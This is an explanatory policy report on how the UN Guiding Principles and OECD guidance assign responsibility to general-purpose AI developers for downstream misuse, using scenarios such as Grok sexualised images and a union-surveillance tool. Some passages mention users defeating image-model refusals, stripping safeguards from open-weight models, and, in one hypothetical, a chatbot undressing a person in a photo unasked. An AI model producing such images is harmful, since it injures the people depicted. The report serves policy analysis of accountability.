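# Are general-purpose AI developers responsible for downstream misuse under the UN Guiding Principles?

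## What do the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company when someone else does the harm?

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, or UNGPs, are 31 principles on what states and companies should do about the harm that business does to people's rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed them between 2005 and 2011 as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) contains the full text, with an official commentary under each principle. It has three parts: the duty of states to protect people against abuse by companies, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and access to remedy for victims. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body for human rights, endorsed the principles without a vote on 16 June 2011 in *Human rights and transnational corporations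 and other business enterprises* (2011).

The UNGPs do not legally bind companies by themselves. Human rights treaties generally place legal obligations on states, and Ruggie's text creates no new ones. The UN human rights office explains in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) that he wrote of a state "duty" but a corporate "responsibility" to mark that difference. The office still does not consider the principles optional, and it treats respect for human rights as the minimum expected of every company everywhere, whether or not the local government enforces it. National laws and commercial contracts often turn parts of that expectation into legal obligations. A company that falls short can lose money and damage its reputation even where no such legal obligation exists.

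The UNGPs apply to companies that build general-purpose AI models, as they do to every business. The UN human rights office introduced B-Tech, its project on technology companies, in *An introduction to the UN Guiding Principles in the age of technology* (2020). But the 2011 text of the UNGPs does not mention AI, so any answer about AI developers has to start from the rules Ruggie wrote for business in general, chiefly Principles 11 to 24.

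### Cause, contribute, directly linked

Under the UNGPs, an adverse impact is a harm that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. Principle 13 distinguishes three ways a company can be involved in one. A company causes an adverse impact when its own activities bring it about, as when a restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race. It contributes when it brings the impact about together with others, or when it facilitates or incentivises someone else's harmful act. A company that has done neither may still be directly linked to the impact if a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services.

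Two definitions in the commentary widen this considerably. "Activities" include omissions, so a company can contribute to harm by failing to act. "Business relationships" cover the whole value chain, from suppliers to those who receive the company's products, and include indirect relationships. A harm can therefore be "directly linked" to a company's product even when there are several other firms in between. The United Nations FAQ states explicitly that a direct link does not require the company's conduct to have played any causal role in the harm.

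The UN human rights office illustrated the categories in its interpretive guide, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012). One of its examples of contribution is a company that gives a government data about internet users, which the government then uses to trace and prosecute dissidents. Its examples of direct linkage include the use of medical scans to screen for female foetuses, so that parents can abort them in favour of boys. These are illustrations, not rulings, since the office wrote of companies "accused of" contributing, and of linkage where the company "may" not have contributed. The scan case clearly resembles that of a general-purpose AI model, because the equipment has many legitimate uses and someone other than its maker chooses the harmful one.

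Different consequences follow under Principles 19 and 22:

| Involvement | What the company should do about the harm | Does it owe remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contribute | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains | Yes, alone or with others |
| Directly linked | Use its leverage, or try to gain some, so that the party doing the harm prevents or reduces it | No, though it may choose to help |

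Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of the party doing the harm. It can come from direct control, contract terms, the company's share of the other party's business, or the harm to the other party's reputation if the company left. A company without enough leverage should try to increase it, for instance by offering incentives or acting jointly with other firms. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether doing so would itself hurt people. The commentary recognises that leaving is harder when a relationship is "crucial", and its example is a partner that provides something essential which the company cannot get elsewhere. That partner is a supplier, so an AI developer reluctant to cut off a large customer would have trouble applying the example to its own case.

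The UN human rights office explains in its FAQ that leverage affects a company's options for dealing with a harm, but not the scope of its responsibility. A company that cannot control its customers can therefore still have responsibility for the harm they do. Influence alone does not create responsibility either. Under Principle 13, a company with great power over a third party is responsible for that party's abuses only if they connect to the company's own activities, operations, products or services.

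Remedy means making good the harm to the people who suffered it, through an apology, restitution, compensation or a guarantee that it will not happen again. A company can owe remedy even if it has the best policies, since the commentary to Principle 22 recognises that such a company may still cause or contribute to a harm it did not foresee. The UNGPs offer no formula for dividing remedy among several responsible parties. If another party is the primary cause and is already providing remedy or answering to a legitimate state body, the United Nations guide advises a contributing company to cooperate with that process, and to defer to it where a parallel one would undermine it. The guide comes closest to a formula in a passage about takeovers, which says that a company that buys another with unremedied abuses should enable remedy "to the extent of the contribution" if the victims have no other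 effective source of it.

### Due diligence, involvement and liability

Different rules determine whether an AI developer has to examine what others do with its model, whether it contributed to a particular harm or is only linked to it, and whether a court would hold it liable. These three questions have different answers, but discussions of AI developers often treat them as one.

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies, addresses, tracks and reports adverse impacts. Principle 17 extends that process to impacts that may be directly linked to a company's products. Due diligence therefore covers downstream misuse, meaning harmful use of a model by a customer or user whether or not the developer's terms forbid it, where a business relationship connects that misuse to the developer. This applies even if no one has shown that the developer contributed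 to the harm. Under the commentary, companies should also start due diligence as early as possible in the development of a new activity and repeat it before major decisions such as a product launch. The United Nations guide lists the use of a long-standing product for new, unintended purposes among the changes that should prompt a company to reassess its risks.

The company has to assess the risk that a customer will harm people in connection with the company's product. The customer's general record matters only as evidence of that risk. If the value chain is too big to check every relationship, Principle 17 lets the company start with the areas of most significant risk. Principle 24 then puts the most severe impacts first. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how far it can be undone, and the guide adds that a low probability does not offset a high severity.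 A company that did not know of an abuse, but should reasonably have found the risk through due diligence, can still expect challenges from the people affected and perhaps in court.

The kind of involvement depends on the facts of each harm, so the same line of business can count as contribution in one case and direct linkage in another. The guide lists loans for activities that led to evictions "in breach of agreed standards" as a case of direct linkage. Two years later, the FAQ listed finance for a construction project that "will entail forced evictions" as a possible contribution. The lender does much the same thing in both cases. The difference seems to be how plainly the harm was part of the plan, though the office gave no reasons.

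The classification matters because it determines who owes remedy. Suppose a man uses an AI image service to make sexual pictures of a colleague and circulates them. He caused the harm. If the company that built the underlying model is only linked to the harm, it should press the service to prevent a repeat, but under the UNGPs it does not owe the colleague remedy. If the company contributed to the harm, say by leaving out a safeguard, it should provide remedy or cooperate in it. Where the man is anonymous or has no money, that difference may determine whether she gets any remedy.

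The company first decides for itself, through its own due diligence, whether it caused or contributed to a harm, and it has an evident interest in the answer. Principle 22 applies when it finds that it did. According to the guide, a company that disputes the allegation cannot be expected to provide remedy until something such as a court order obliges it to, but it is often well advised to join in negotiation or mediation.

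That is one of the few places where responsibility under the UNGPs overlaps with legal liability. Otherwise the commentary to Principle 12 keeps them separate and leaves liability largely to national law. A company can contribute to an adverse impact without breaking any law, and it can lose a civil case over its part in a harm even if no one raises human rights. Criminal complicity is narrower still. According to the commentary, international criminal case law mostly requires that an accomplice knowingly gave practical help or encouragement, and that this made a substantial difference to the crime. Principle 13 doesn't include the knowledge requirement or the word "substantial", though the OECD's own standards require a contribution to be substantial. Good due diligence should help a company defend itself against legal claims but, according to the commentary, won't automatically absolve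 it of liability.

### Developers, deployers and users

In this report, a developer builds a general-purpose model, a deployer puts an AI system into use or offers it to others, and a user operates the system and receives its output. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, by BSR, an organisation that carries out human rights assessments for companies, divides the chain further, adding data suppliers at the top and "downstream developers", who build applications on someone else's model. In its fictional example, an AI lab sells access to its model, a software firm uses the model to build a tool that summarises meetings, and a pharmaceutical company buys the tool for its employees. If one of those employees misused the tool, two firms would stand between the lab and that employee. Under the UN definition of a business relationship, that distance does not by itself free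 the lab of responsibility.

The roles describe activities, and one company can hold several. With ChatGPT, BSR counts OpenAI as data supplier, model developer, application developer and deployer. When another firm buys access to the same model and builds its own product on it, OpenAI is only the developer for that product. OpenAI can defend itself by saying that someone else is the deployer only in the second case. The OECD's voluntary due diligence guidance for AI, published in 2026, groups companies differently. According to OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, it puts companies that design, develop and deploy AI into a single group, between the suppliers of inputs and the businesses that use AI.

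The UN text describes business relationships in terms of business partners and "entities", words that suit organisations better than individual users. BSR treats a company's relationship with its users as a business relationship, so harm done by a user can be directly linked to the company. This is an interpretation, but a sensible one for consumer products, where the developer may deal with millions of individuals under its own terms of service.

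More than one party can be involved in the same harm. BSR's *Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025) describes a chatbot that leaks people's addresses and bank details. The data supplier had left personal information in the training data, the model developer had not applied privacy techniques in training, the application's maker had no policy against prompts likely to extract such data, and users tried to get the chatbot to leak details about people they knew. BSR does not sort these roles into cause, contribution and linkage. But the developer's failure to apply privacy techniques is an omission, and the commentary to Principle 13 counts omissions as activities. The users' misconduct would not by itself reduce the developer's involvement to a direct link.

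What a developer can do about misuse depends on how it releases the model. With a hosted service, the model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud provider runs, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer can filter requests, update safeguards and close an account. But it sees only part of how the model is used, because a customer's product may sit between the developer and the people using the model, and BSR observes that developers have no commercial need to engage with the firms building on their models beyond the sale.

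Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines. BSR recognizes benefits of open release, including outside scrutiny and cheaper research, but describes the download as "severing the connection" between the developer and those downstream, who can strip out the safeguards and release the altered model again. In BSR's assessment, the developer can then do almost nothing to reduce the risk. In the terms of Principle 19, an open-weight developer therefore has most of its leverage before release, while it can still decide what safety testing to do, what to publish and whether to publish at all.

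## What have the UN and the OECD said about AI developers?

The UN and the OECD both expect a developer to look for harm that other people might do with its model. Both also accept that a technology company can contribute to such harm, so a developer cannot assume that it is at most directly linked to a customer's misuse. It is harder to say when the developer of a general-purpose model contributes to harm rather than being only directly linked to it. The OECD tried to illustrate the difference in 2026, but its examples concern either more specialised products or a developer's own failings.

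### The B-Tech papers

In December 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) B-Tech Project published two papers on "end-use", meaning what people do with a technology product once they have it. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) says that a company's causing or contributing to harm "can include situations when a third party is using that company's product" to cause the harm.

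"Can include" leaves open which situations count. B-Tech does name company activities that might contribute to harm, including product design, promotion, selling and licensing, and it expects the company to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent this. For an AI developer, this means that selling to a harmful customer matters, but so could an earlier choice about safeguards, made before the model had any customers.

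The companion paper, *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), covers the earlier step of finding the risks. OHCHR B-Tech had in mind technology companies whose products can be used at scale, almost anywhere, by many different institutions or individuals. It was writing about technology companies generally, but the description fits general-purpose AI models well. B-Tech expects such a company to consider a wide range of rights at risk, looking at the use of its products as well as their design and sale, and then to concentrate on the most serious, widespread or lasting harms. The company should also consult outside stakeholders before it settles its assessment, and explain the result to them afterwards.

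In September 2023, B-Tech called for regulation covering the full AI value chain, including end uses, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023). In November, after six months of research and consultation, it published a main paper on developing and deploying generative AI responsibly, a taxonomy of the human rights harms connected to the technology, and an overview of company practice.

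In its announcement of those papers, *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023), the UN B-Tech Project wrote that thorough human rights due diligence by developers of foundation models "will provide an important basis for risk management" across the value chain. Foundation models are the large models on which other firms build their products. A firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model, for example, cannot examine the training data or repeat the safety tests, so it depends on what the developer found and passed on.

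That is a strong reason for developers to do due diligence, but it does not establish that they contribute to later harms, because due diligence also covers harms that are only directly linked to a company. It also does not excuse the firm behind the tutoring app, since B-Tech applies the UNGPs to suppliers, companies involved in building and running AI systems, and companies that use them.

### UN reports since 2025

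The UN human rights office (OHCHR) presented a report on technology companies and AI to the 59th session of the Human Rights Council in 2025. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles* summarises the report's recommendations. States should require companies to carry out human rights due diligence throughout an AI system's life, and should ensure that victims have effective remedies. Companies that develop or use AI should carry out that due diligence, set up grievance mechanisms, engage with affected people and communicate openly about risks. Investors should favour companies that respect human rights when using and developing AI.

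These recommendations describe a process. A developer could follow all of them and still dispute whether it had contributed to a given harm.

A second report to the same session came from the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a body of independent experts that promotes the UNGPs. It covers states and businesses that buy and deploy AI without developing it. It would cover a bank that buys a credit-scoring system, for example, but not the company that built it, so a developer can't cite the report as evidence that the UN places responsibility on deployers rather than developers.

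CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a later report in which the human rights office again addressed mainly states. The office said that states should refrain from deploying an AI system, or prohibit particular uses of it, where they cannot effectively mitigate its risks. It named policing, border management, migration, welfare administration and military applications as areas that may need stronger limits. It also wants states to apply a combination of regulation, supervision and incentives to companies, in line with the UNGPs. If states follow that advice, some of what the UNGPs now expect developers to do voluntarily would become enforceable.

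B-Tech's newest work focuses on products further down the value chain. With BSR, the organisation that mapped the generative AI value chain, it has launched a workstream on products that companies customise or fine-tune (train further for a narrower purpose) from foundation models. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, a summary of a meeting on AI governance in Geneva, lists practical due diligence tools for AI product teams among its aims. Such tools should help most where a product's purpose and users are known. The company that trained the underlying model has to consider many products, including ones that nobody has built yet.

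### The OECD's standard for contribution

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has its own standard for companies, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct, which it last updated in 2023. Companies follow the Guidelines voluntarily, but governments have committed to promote them. The Guidelines use the same three kinds of involvement as the UNGPs, and the OECD considers the two standards aligned. The OECD's reading of "contribute" is therefore good evidence of what the word means under the UNGPs, although it does not bind the UN.

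The Guidelines also have a complaints procedure. Any person or organisation can bring a case about a company's conduct to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government maintains. The contact point offers mediation or conciliation, must publish a final statement and may make recommendations. Unlike a court, it cannot award damages, but it could examine how a particular developer was involved in a particular harm.

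Two OECD committees approved guidance on applying these standards to AI in January 2026. More than 100 experts from governments, companies, civil society and workers' organisations had worked on the underlying material, and OECD Watch, trade unions and business representatives commented. The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available through any channel, expressly including open-source distribution. Under the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, which the OECD would call a user. A developer can therefore be deploying a system in the OECD's sense even when its customer is the deployer under EU law.

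The OECD defines contribution much as the UNGPs do, but requires it to be substantial, which it explains only as excluding "minor or trivial contributions". On that wording, a developer can contribute to a harm without being its main cause, or even one of its two or three most important causes. The developer could still argue that a model which saved a harasser five minutes of typing made a trivial difference, and for some kinds of misuse it would be right.

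The OECD adds that once a company has deployed or sold an AI system, contribution or direct linkage to harm can often be associated with design risks the company did not mitigate, or with high-risk end users. A developer can use this to identify where it might be involved in harm, but the OECD's sentence covers contribution and linkage together, so the developer can't use it to determine which applies.

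### Foreseeable misuse and thousands of customers

A developer has to identify risks before it can assess its involvement in them. The OECD asks it to consider harm from a system's intended use and also from "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse". It notes that people can repurpose AI systems for harmful ends even when the design was innocent. In one of its examples, an impact is foreseeable because the system's functions resemble those of other systems that bad actors have misused in numerous reported cases. Misuse of another company's system can therefore make similar misuse of a developer's own system foreseeable. The maker of a new image model could hardly call sexual deepfakes unforeseeable just because nobody had yet made one with that model. The OECD also lists explicit images created for harassment and blackmail among its examples of grave impacts.

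General-purpose AI makes this kind of inquiry very large. The OECD acknowledges that a company may be "linked" to harm that hundreds or even thousands of its customers and partners do with one system. It does not expect the company to investigate every customer. The company should start with the general areas where the risk is most significant, judged by severity and likelihood together. If some risks are unlikely but very severe and others are likely but milder, the developer should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers most significant at the time. It should also be able to show, with targets and deadlines, that its priorities are credible.

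That passage is about the order in which a company should tackle its risks. The OECD discusses the kinds of involvement separately, with no exemption for general-purpose systems, so the word "linked" in the passage doesn't mean that the OECD regards developers of these systems as only ever directly linked to misuse.

The OECD's suggestions for reducing misuse are fairly concrete:

- refusing to work with particular users or groups where the risk is significant
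- limiting how many outputs a system can produce in an hour
- filtering outputs or restricting a system's capabilities
- prohibiting certain applications
- suspending the system, temporarily or for good

The OECD also mentions collecting information about customers' identities and releasing a system gradually as evidence about its risks comes in. After a sale, a company might still exert leverage by withholding updates, support or the servers that run the system. The OECD warns that licence terms may be difficult to enforce for fully downloadable systems. These are examples for companies to consider, and the OECD does not expect every company to adopt all of them. They give some idea of what a complainant might call a missing safeguard, but they do not set a minimum.

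Like B-Tech, the OECD thinks that due diligence by foundation model developers can serve many other companies. It counts these developers among the "control points", the small number of firms that have direct or indirect relationships with many others. A company that uses AI may get some assurance from checking that the developer is doing its own due diligence, instead of examining everyone else in the chain. This works only if the developer's due diligence is good, since hundreds of customers that relied on it may also miss any risk the developer misses. The OECD also insists that companies should not shift their responsibility to others.

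### The OECD's scenarios

The OECD illustrates the three kinds of involvement with fictional companies. One scenario has two versions, which makes four cases in all:

| What happened | The AI company's involvement | The OECD's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A generative AI company trained its model on users' private data without properly informing them, and the model leaked private data | Caused the harm | The company's own failures |
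| A firm bought a worker-surveillance system, which helped it decide to dismiss suspected union organisers | The system's seller contributed | The intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer had a bad record |
| An academic institution got the same system for a study of productivity, then also monitored its own employees without their informed consent | The seller did not substantially facilitate the harm | The reported use was not likely to cause harm, and the customer was not foreseeably high-risk |
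| A data supplier had workers label graphic medical images without mental health support, and a company used the data to train a system that detects skin cancer | The company was directly linked | It had a business relationship with the supplier but did not cause or contribute to the harm |

The two surveillance cases are the most useful for a developer because the product is the same in both and only the customer differs. The warehouse firm that dismissed the union organisers had reportedly been fined for unlawful union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, so the seller had a warning but sold to it anyway. In the academic institution's case, the seller had no such warning and had been told of a harmless purpose.

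The system was the same in both cases, so its safeguards were presumably just as weak. If weak safeguards alone amounted to contribution, the seller would have contributed to the institution's misuse too. The OECD seems to require something more, such as a harmful intended use or a customer with a bad record. It does not classify the seller's involvement in the institution's misuse, but direct linkage is the obvious category, because the harm occurred through the seller's product and its customer.

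The OECD also expects the seller to foresee surprisingly little. An employer that acquires software for monitoring workers might well be tempted to monitor its own workers. Yet the OECD lets the seller rely on the customer's reported purpose, at least when nothing in the customer's record casts doubt on it. A developer of general-purpose AI would welcome that reasoning, since most of its customers have ordinary purposes and no record of abuse.

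But this reasoning is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose the warehouse firm had asked a general-purpose model to pick out staff messages that mentioned a union, instead of buying the specialist system. The workers would suffer much the same harm, but the model's developer did not design it for surveillance and may know nothing about the firm beyond its payment details. On those facts, the developer looks like the seller in the academic case. However, the OECD lists the management of workers among potentially high-risk uses of AI, and it expects developers to consider foreseeable misuse. A developer that had identified this risk, could have reduced it with little effort and chose to do nothing looks more like the seller that contributed to the harm.

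The scenarios don't show which comparison is better. Two of the three grounds for finding contribution depend on a single intended use and a customer whom the seller has assessed, and general-purpose models tend to have neither. The only scenario about generative AI doesn't involve misuse of the model. The company itself violated people's privacy through its handling of their data.

In the skin cancer case, which concerns a supplier, the OECD says that a company's direct linkage may become a contribution over time if it keeps buying from the supplier and does nothing about the conditions there. More generally, the OECD says that any kind of involvement can change as events develop, and that it depends partly on how far the company's due diligence has reduced the risk. By the same logic, a developer that learns of a customer's misuse and keeps serving that customer without taking any steps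 would find it increasingly hard to describe itself as merely linked to the harm. The OECD does not specify how much the developer must know or how long it may take to respond.

### Are individual users "business relationships"?

In the OECD's scenarios, both customers that misuse a product are organisations. But many people who misuse general-purpose models are private individuals, and it is less clear how the three kinds of involvement apply to them.

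The difficulty comes from direct linkage, which by definition requires a business relationship, whereas contribution does not. B-Tech wrote in 2020 of a "third party" using a product to cause harm, and mentioned a business relationship only when discussing linkage. So a developer can contribute to harm done by an individual whether or not that individual counts as a business relationship. The OECD's 2023 Guidelines similarly accept that a company can contribute to harm that consumers cause, although they generally do not treat individual consumers as business relationships.

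In any case, due diligence covers individuals who use the technology. B-Tech included them among the users whose conduct a technology company should consider. The OECD's AI guidance reserves the label "users" for enterprises when it divides companies into groups, but it lists individuals among the types of user that a developer should consider when looking for risks. Several of its measures against misuse, such as hourly limits on outputs, would work on individuals as well as companies.

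Whether individual users count as business relationships matters most when the developer has not contributed to the harm. If a user who harasses someone counts as one, as BSR's approach implies, the developer is directly linked to the harassment and should use its leverage to stop it, for example by closing the account. If the user does not count as one, the developer may not be involved in the harm under any of the three categories, even though it could close the account.

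A strict reading produces an odd result. Suppose the harasser makes sexual images of a colleague with an app that another firm has built on the developer's model. The developer clearly has a business relationship with that firm, so the harm can be directly linked to the developer through it. If he makes the same images with the developer's own chatbot, no other firm is involved, and a strict reading would find no such link, even though this is where the developer has the most control. BSR's broader reading avoids this problem. Under the strict reading, the developer's responsibility in the chatbot case would depend on whether it contributed to the harm.

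## When does a developer contribute to misuse?

Much of the thinking about the line between linkage and contribution comes from a dispute about banks. In early 2017 the Thun Group, whose members included Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published a discussion paper on how the UNGPs apply to banking. The banks argued that they would generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as how they treat employees. They said that if a client used a loan to hurt people, the bank would at most be directly linked to the harm, and so would not owe remedy. An AI developer that places all responsibility for misuse on its customers takes much the same position.

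Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, replied that the UNGPs offer no basis for this. He described a continuum between contribution and linkage. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it could or should have known about it, and the quality of its efforts to address it.

Ruggie's example was a general corporate loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. The bank should investigate such a client very thoroughly and attach strict conditions to the loan. If it did neither and lent the money anyway, Ruggie would place it "squarely in 'contribution' territory", even though the loan was not for any particular project. A general-purpose model is also not tied to a particular use, so a developer can't show that it didn't contribute just by pointing out that its product has many uses. Ruggie conceded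 that the real difficulty for banks is getting enough information about less obviously risky clients. Most of a developer's customers are of that kind.

### How the tests differ

Later that year the UN human rights office, OHCHR, advised BankTrack, a non-governmental organisation, on the same question. It distinguished between incentivising harm and facilitating it. A bank incentivises harm if, for example, it advises a client to cut costs on a construction project in a way that makes the client much more likely to destroy local people's livelihoods. Facilitation is less obvious, because lending is not inherently harmful and the client decides how to use the money. But a bank may facilitate harm if it knew or should have known of a risk with a particular client or project and did nothing to make the client deal with it. If the bank knew of the risk and took reasonable steps, OHCHR would in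 principle consider it only linked to the harm.

The OECD listed factors very similar to Ruggie's in its 2018 due diligence guidance for companies in all industries. It added that a company does not necessarily contribute to harm by creating the general conditions that make it possible. To count as a contribution, the company's activity should "substantially increase the risk" of the harm.

| | Ruggie, 2017 | OHCHR, 2017 | OECD, 2018 |
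|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | How far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm | Contribution, if a specific decision gave the client an incentive to do harm | How far the company's activity increased the risk |
| Knowledge and foreseeability | Could or should have known | Knew or should have known of a risk with a particular client or project | Could or should have known of the harm or the potential for it |
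| Omissions | Lending without investigation or conditions can be contribution | Ignoring a risk the company should have known about can be contribution | Omissions count as activities |
| Safeguards | Quality of the company's mitigating steps | Whether the steps were reasonable, and the quality of due diligence | How far the steps actually reduced the risk |
| Minimum effect | None stated | More than trivial or minor | Substantial |

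The UNGPs have no threshold like the OECD's, but this difference in the bottom row matters less than it seems to. OHCHR reasoned that an action with only a trivial effect on the client would not make the harm more likely, and so would not be a contribution.

The difference over safeguards could matter more. Suppose a developer trains its image model to refuse requests for sexual images of real people and tests the refusals carefully, but users find a way around them within a week. OHCHR's advice favours the developer, because the developer took reasonable steps. The OECD's wording is less favourable, because it is based on the reduction in risk, which was small here. Either way, the developer would need to respond once it learned that the safeguard had failed.

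Developers often know that a type of misuse is common without knowing which customer will attempt it. OHCHR's reference to "a particular client or project" also seems helpful to them here, but one of the OECD's examples suggests that general knowledge can be enough. In the example, a retailer sets a delivery deadline that it knows from similar products is unrealistic, and restricts its manufacturer's use of subcontractors. The OECD considers excessive overtime highly foreseeable, partly because short deadlines commonly lead to it in that industry. The retailer doesn't need evidence that this particular manufacturer overworks its staff. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows people use image models to make fake nude images of their colleagues can contribute to that misuse without knowing which users will attempt it.

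None of the three explains what baseline to use when asking whether the developer's conduct increased the risk. Almost any release makes some misuse easier than it would be without the model. It seems more sensible to compare the release with the same release plus the precautions a careful developer would have taken. That fits OHCHR's view that the problem is the failure to act on a risk rather than the service itself.

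Lawyers have found the three categories hard to apply too. Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017) was an early attempt to define them concretely. Van Ho's *Defining the Relationships* (2021) still found "confusion and uncertainty" about these terms, which determine when a company owes remedy, and proposed a new system for interpreting them.

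### BSR's looser definition

In its 2025 assessment of the generative AI value chain, BSR defines contribution more loosely than the OECD does. A company can contribute alongside others, or by "enabling or incentivizing" them to cause harm, and the definition does not require a substantial effect. BSR also traces harms to each company's "actions or omissions", so a developer might enable harm by failing to act. For developers of foundation models, the omissions it lists include weak safeguards, incomplete testing and telling other firms too little about a model's risks.

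One of BSR's examples is a music tool that produces lyrics inciting violence against women. The model's developer had used a test designed around Western contexts, which missed toxic lyrics in other languages. A user had also deliberately tried to get around the tool's protections. If enabling harm is enough to count as contribution, the developer's poor testing might qualify. Under the OECD's test, we would first need to know whether better testing would have made much difference against such a determined user.

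BSR does not treat every such omission as a contribution. It says that some of the actions and omissions in its examples may be necessary to create a product, and that a company's connection to a harm varies with the situation. It also describes the whole value chain as a series of "relationships of enablement", in which model developers enable the firms that build on their models. If enabling always counted as contributing, developers would contribute to practically everything people did with their models, and direct linkage would hardly ever apply to them. BSR keeps direct linkage as a separate category, so its definition of contribution needs a further limit, such as those in the OECD and OHCHR tests.

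Four BSR employees wrote the assessment. They thank people at OpenAI, Google, the OECD and civil society groups, as well as the UN's B-Tech Project, for their input. The acknowledgements do not name a funder. BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Despite these ties, the assessment's definition does not favour developers.

BSR is more sympathetic to developers on safeguards. It thinks comprehensive protection in the foundation model may be neither possible nor appropriate, because the same output can be harmful in one product and fine in another. For example, a children's tutoring chatbot should never say "I will kill you", but a character in a thriller might. This is a good reason not to blame a developer for every missing filter, but it is a much weaker defence when the output would be harmful in nearly any product, as with sexual images of real people who have not consented.

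### A fraudster who hides their purpose

Suppose a man tells a hosted chatbot that he runs a debt-collection agency and asks for a polite letter about an overdue bill. He then sends the letter to hundreds of pensioners who owe nothing. He has caused the harm, but the developer probably hasn't contributed to it, because the man could easily have written the letter himself and his request looked like thousands of honest ones.

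OHCHR likewise did not consider a bank to have contributed to harm when its client broke safety rules, agreed standards and the client's own policies. The chatbot's developer should still close the man's account once it learns of the fraud.

The developer would be moving towards contribution if it had kept serving the man despite good evidence of misuse. For example, his account might have requested the same letter in the names of forty different agencies, or a victim's bank might have reported the account a month earlier.

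The type of product matters too. Suppose the man had used a voice-cloning tool that copied any voice from a short recording without checking for consent. If he had used it to imitate a pensioner's grandson, the tool would have supplied much more of the deception, and the developer could easily have foreseen this use. The man's lie would also be a poor excuse for the developer, which could have used a check that didn't depend on his honesty.

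### Sexualised images made with Grok

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. xAI had both developed the model and offered the chatbot to the public, so it could not say that another company had chosen to deploy the model.

xAI also could not plausibly call this misuse unforeseeable. About a year earlier, BSR had named nonconsensual sexual images as a risk of generative AI and described a sharp increase in apps for "undressing" women in photographs after the release of open image models.

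If Grok's safeguards let it produce such images in response to plain requests, xAI contributed to the harm under any of the three tests. Users had to do little more than ask, the risk was well known, and a company that runs its own image service can block requests or check images before showing them to anyone. The users would still be responsible for what they asked for and what they did with the images.

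The case would be closer if xAI had tested strong safeguards before launch, users had needed elaborate tricks to defeat them, and the company had fixed the weakness promptly. OHCHR's reasoning would then point towards linkage. A slow response to complaints would strengthen the case for contribution even if the original safeguards had been reasonable, since OHCHR agrees with the OECD that linkage can turn into contribution over time. Putting the feature behind a subscription would be a reasonable step only if it reduced the abuse.

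A company in xAI's position can also cause harm. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to change the background of a holiday photograph, and it also removes the clothes of the person in the photograph. The user did not ask for a sexual image, so this is not misuse. The company's own activity was enough to produce the image.

### A surveillance product built on a hosted model

A software firm pays for access to a model and uses it to build a tool that searches employees' messages for signs that they want to form a union. It sells the tool to employers, who dismiss the people it identifies. The OECD's 2026 scenarios concerned a system designed for surveillance, whereas here the AI developer supplies only a general-purpose model.

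The developer is at least directly linked to the dismissals, and OHCHR says that contribution, like direct linkage, can extend beyond a company's immediate client. Whether the developer contributed depends largely on what it knew about the software firm, or would have learned from reasonable checks.

For banks, OHCHR recommends a minimum level of screening for all activities and closer analysis of high-risk clients and transactions. If the software firm had described itself as a maker of office tools and the developer had found nothing to contradict that, linkage would fairly describe the developer's involvement. But if the firm's website had advertised "union risk alerts", even a basic check would have revealed the problem. Supplying the model without asking further questions or setting conditions would then be quite similar to making Ruggie's prison loan.

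Contribution would be still more likely if the developer had given practical help, such as its engineers helping the firm adapt the model to recognise union organisers, or its sales staff suggesting workplace monitoring as a promising market. These are specific decisions that make the harm more likely, as the bank's advice on cutting costs did. The developer would have a good case that it was only linked to the harm if it had agreed with the firm that the model would not be used for covert monitoring, checked that the firm was complying, and cut off access when it found that the firm was not. An unenforced ban in its terms of use would count for much less. OHCHR says that a company that ignores its own policies may still act without regard to human rights risks.

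### An open-weight model after release

If someone downloads an open-weight image model, removes its safeguards and uses it to run an undressing app, the developer cannot cut off the app's access to the model or alter the copy on the app's server. The main decision to examine is therefore the developer's decision to release the model.

BSR notes that people have already modified open image models, including Stable Diffusion, to remove safeguards against this kind of use. A company releasing a similar model now should expect the same to happen. There would be a strong case that the company contributed to the misuse if it relied on a safeguard that its own tests had shown to be easy to remove, and if it could have changed the training data to make the model much worse at producing sexual images.

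The case that the developer contributed would be weaker if the misuse was unknown at the time of release, or if the person who modified the model added the harmful ability with their own training data. It is also weaker for a text model that someone later adapts to write abusive messages than for an image model that could produce sexual images of real people from the start. The OECD's point about general conditions applies more naturally to the text model.

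The developer might also argue that its release hardly increased the risk because other models with the same abilities were already available. That could be true, but the developer would need to show that those models were equally capable and equally easy to misuse. The argument also gets weaker if every developer makes it, since together their releases might make the abuse much easier and more common.

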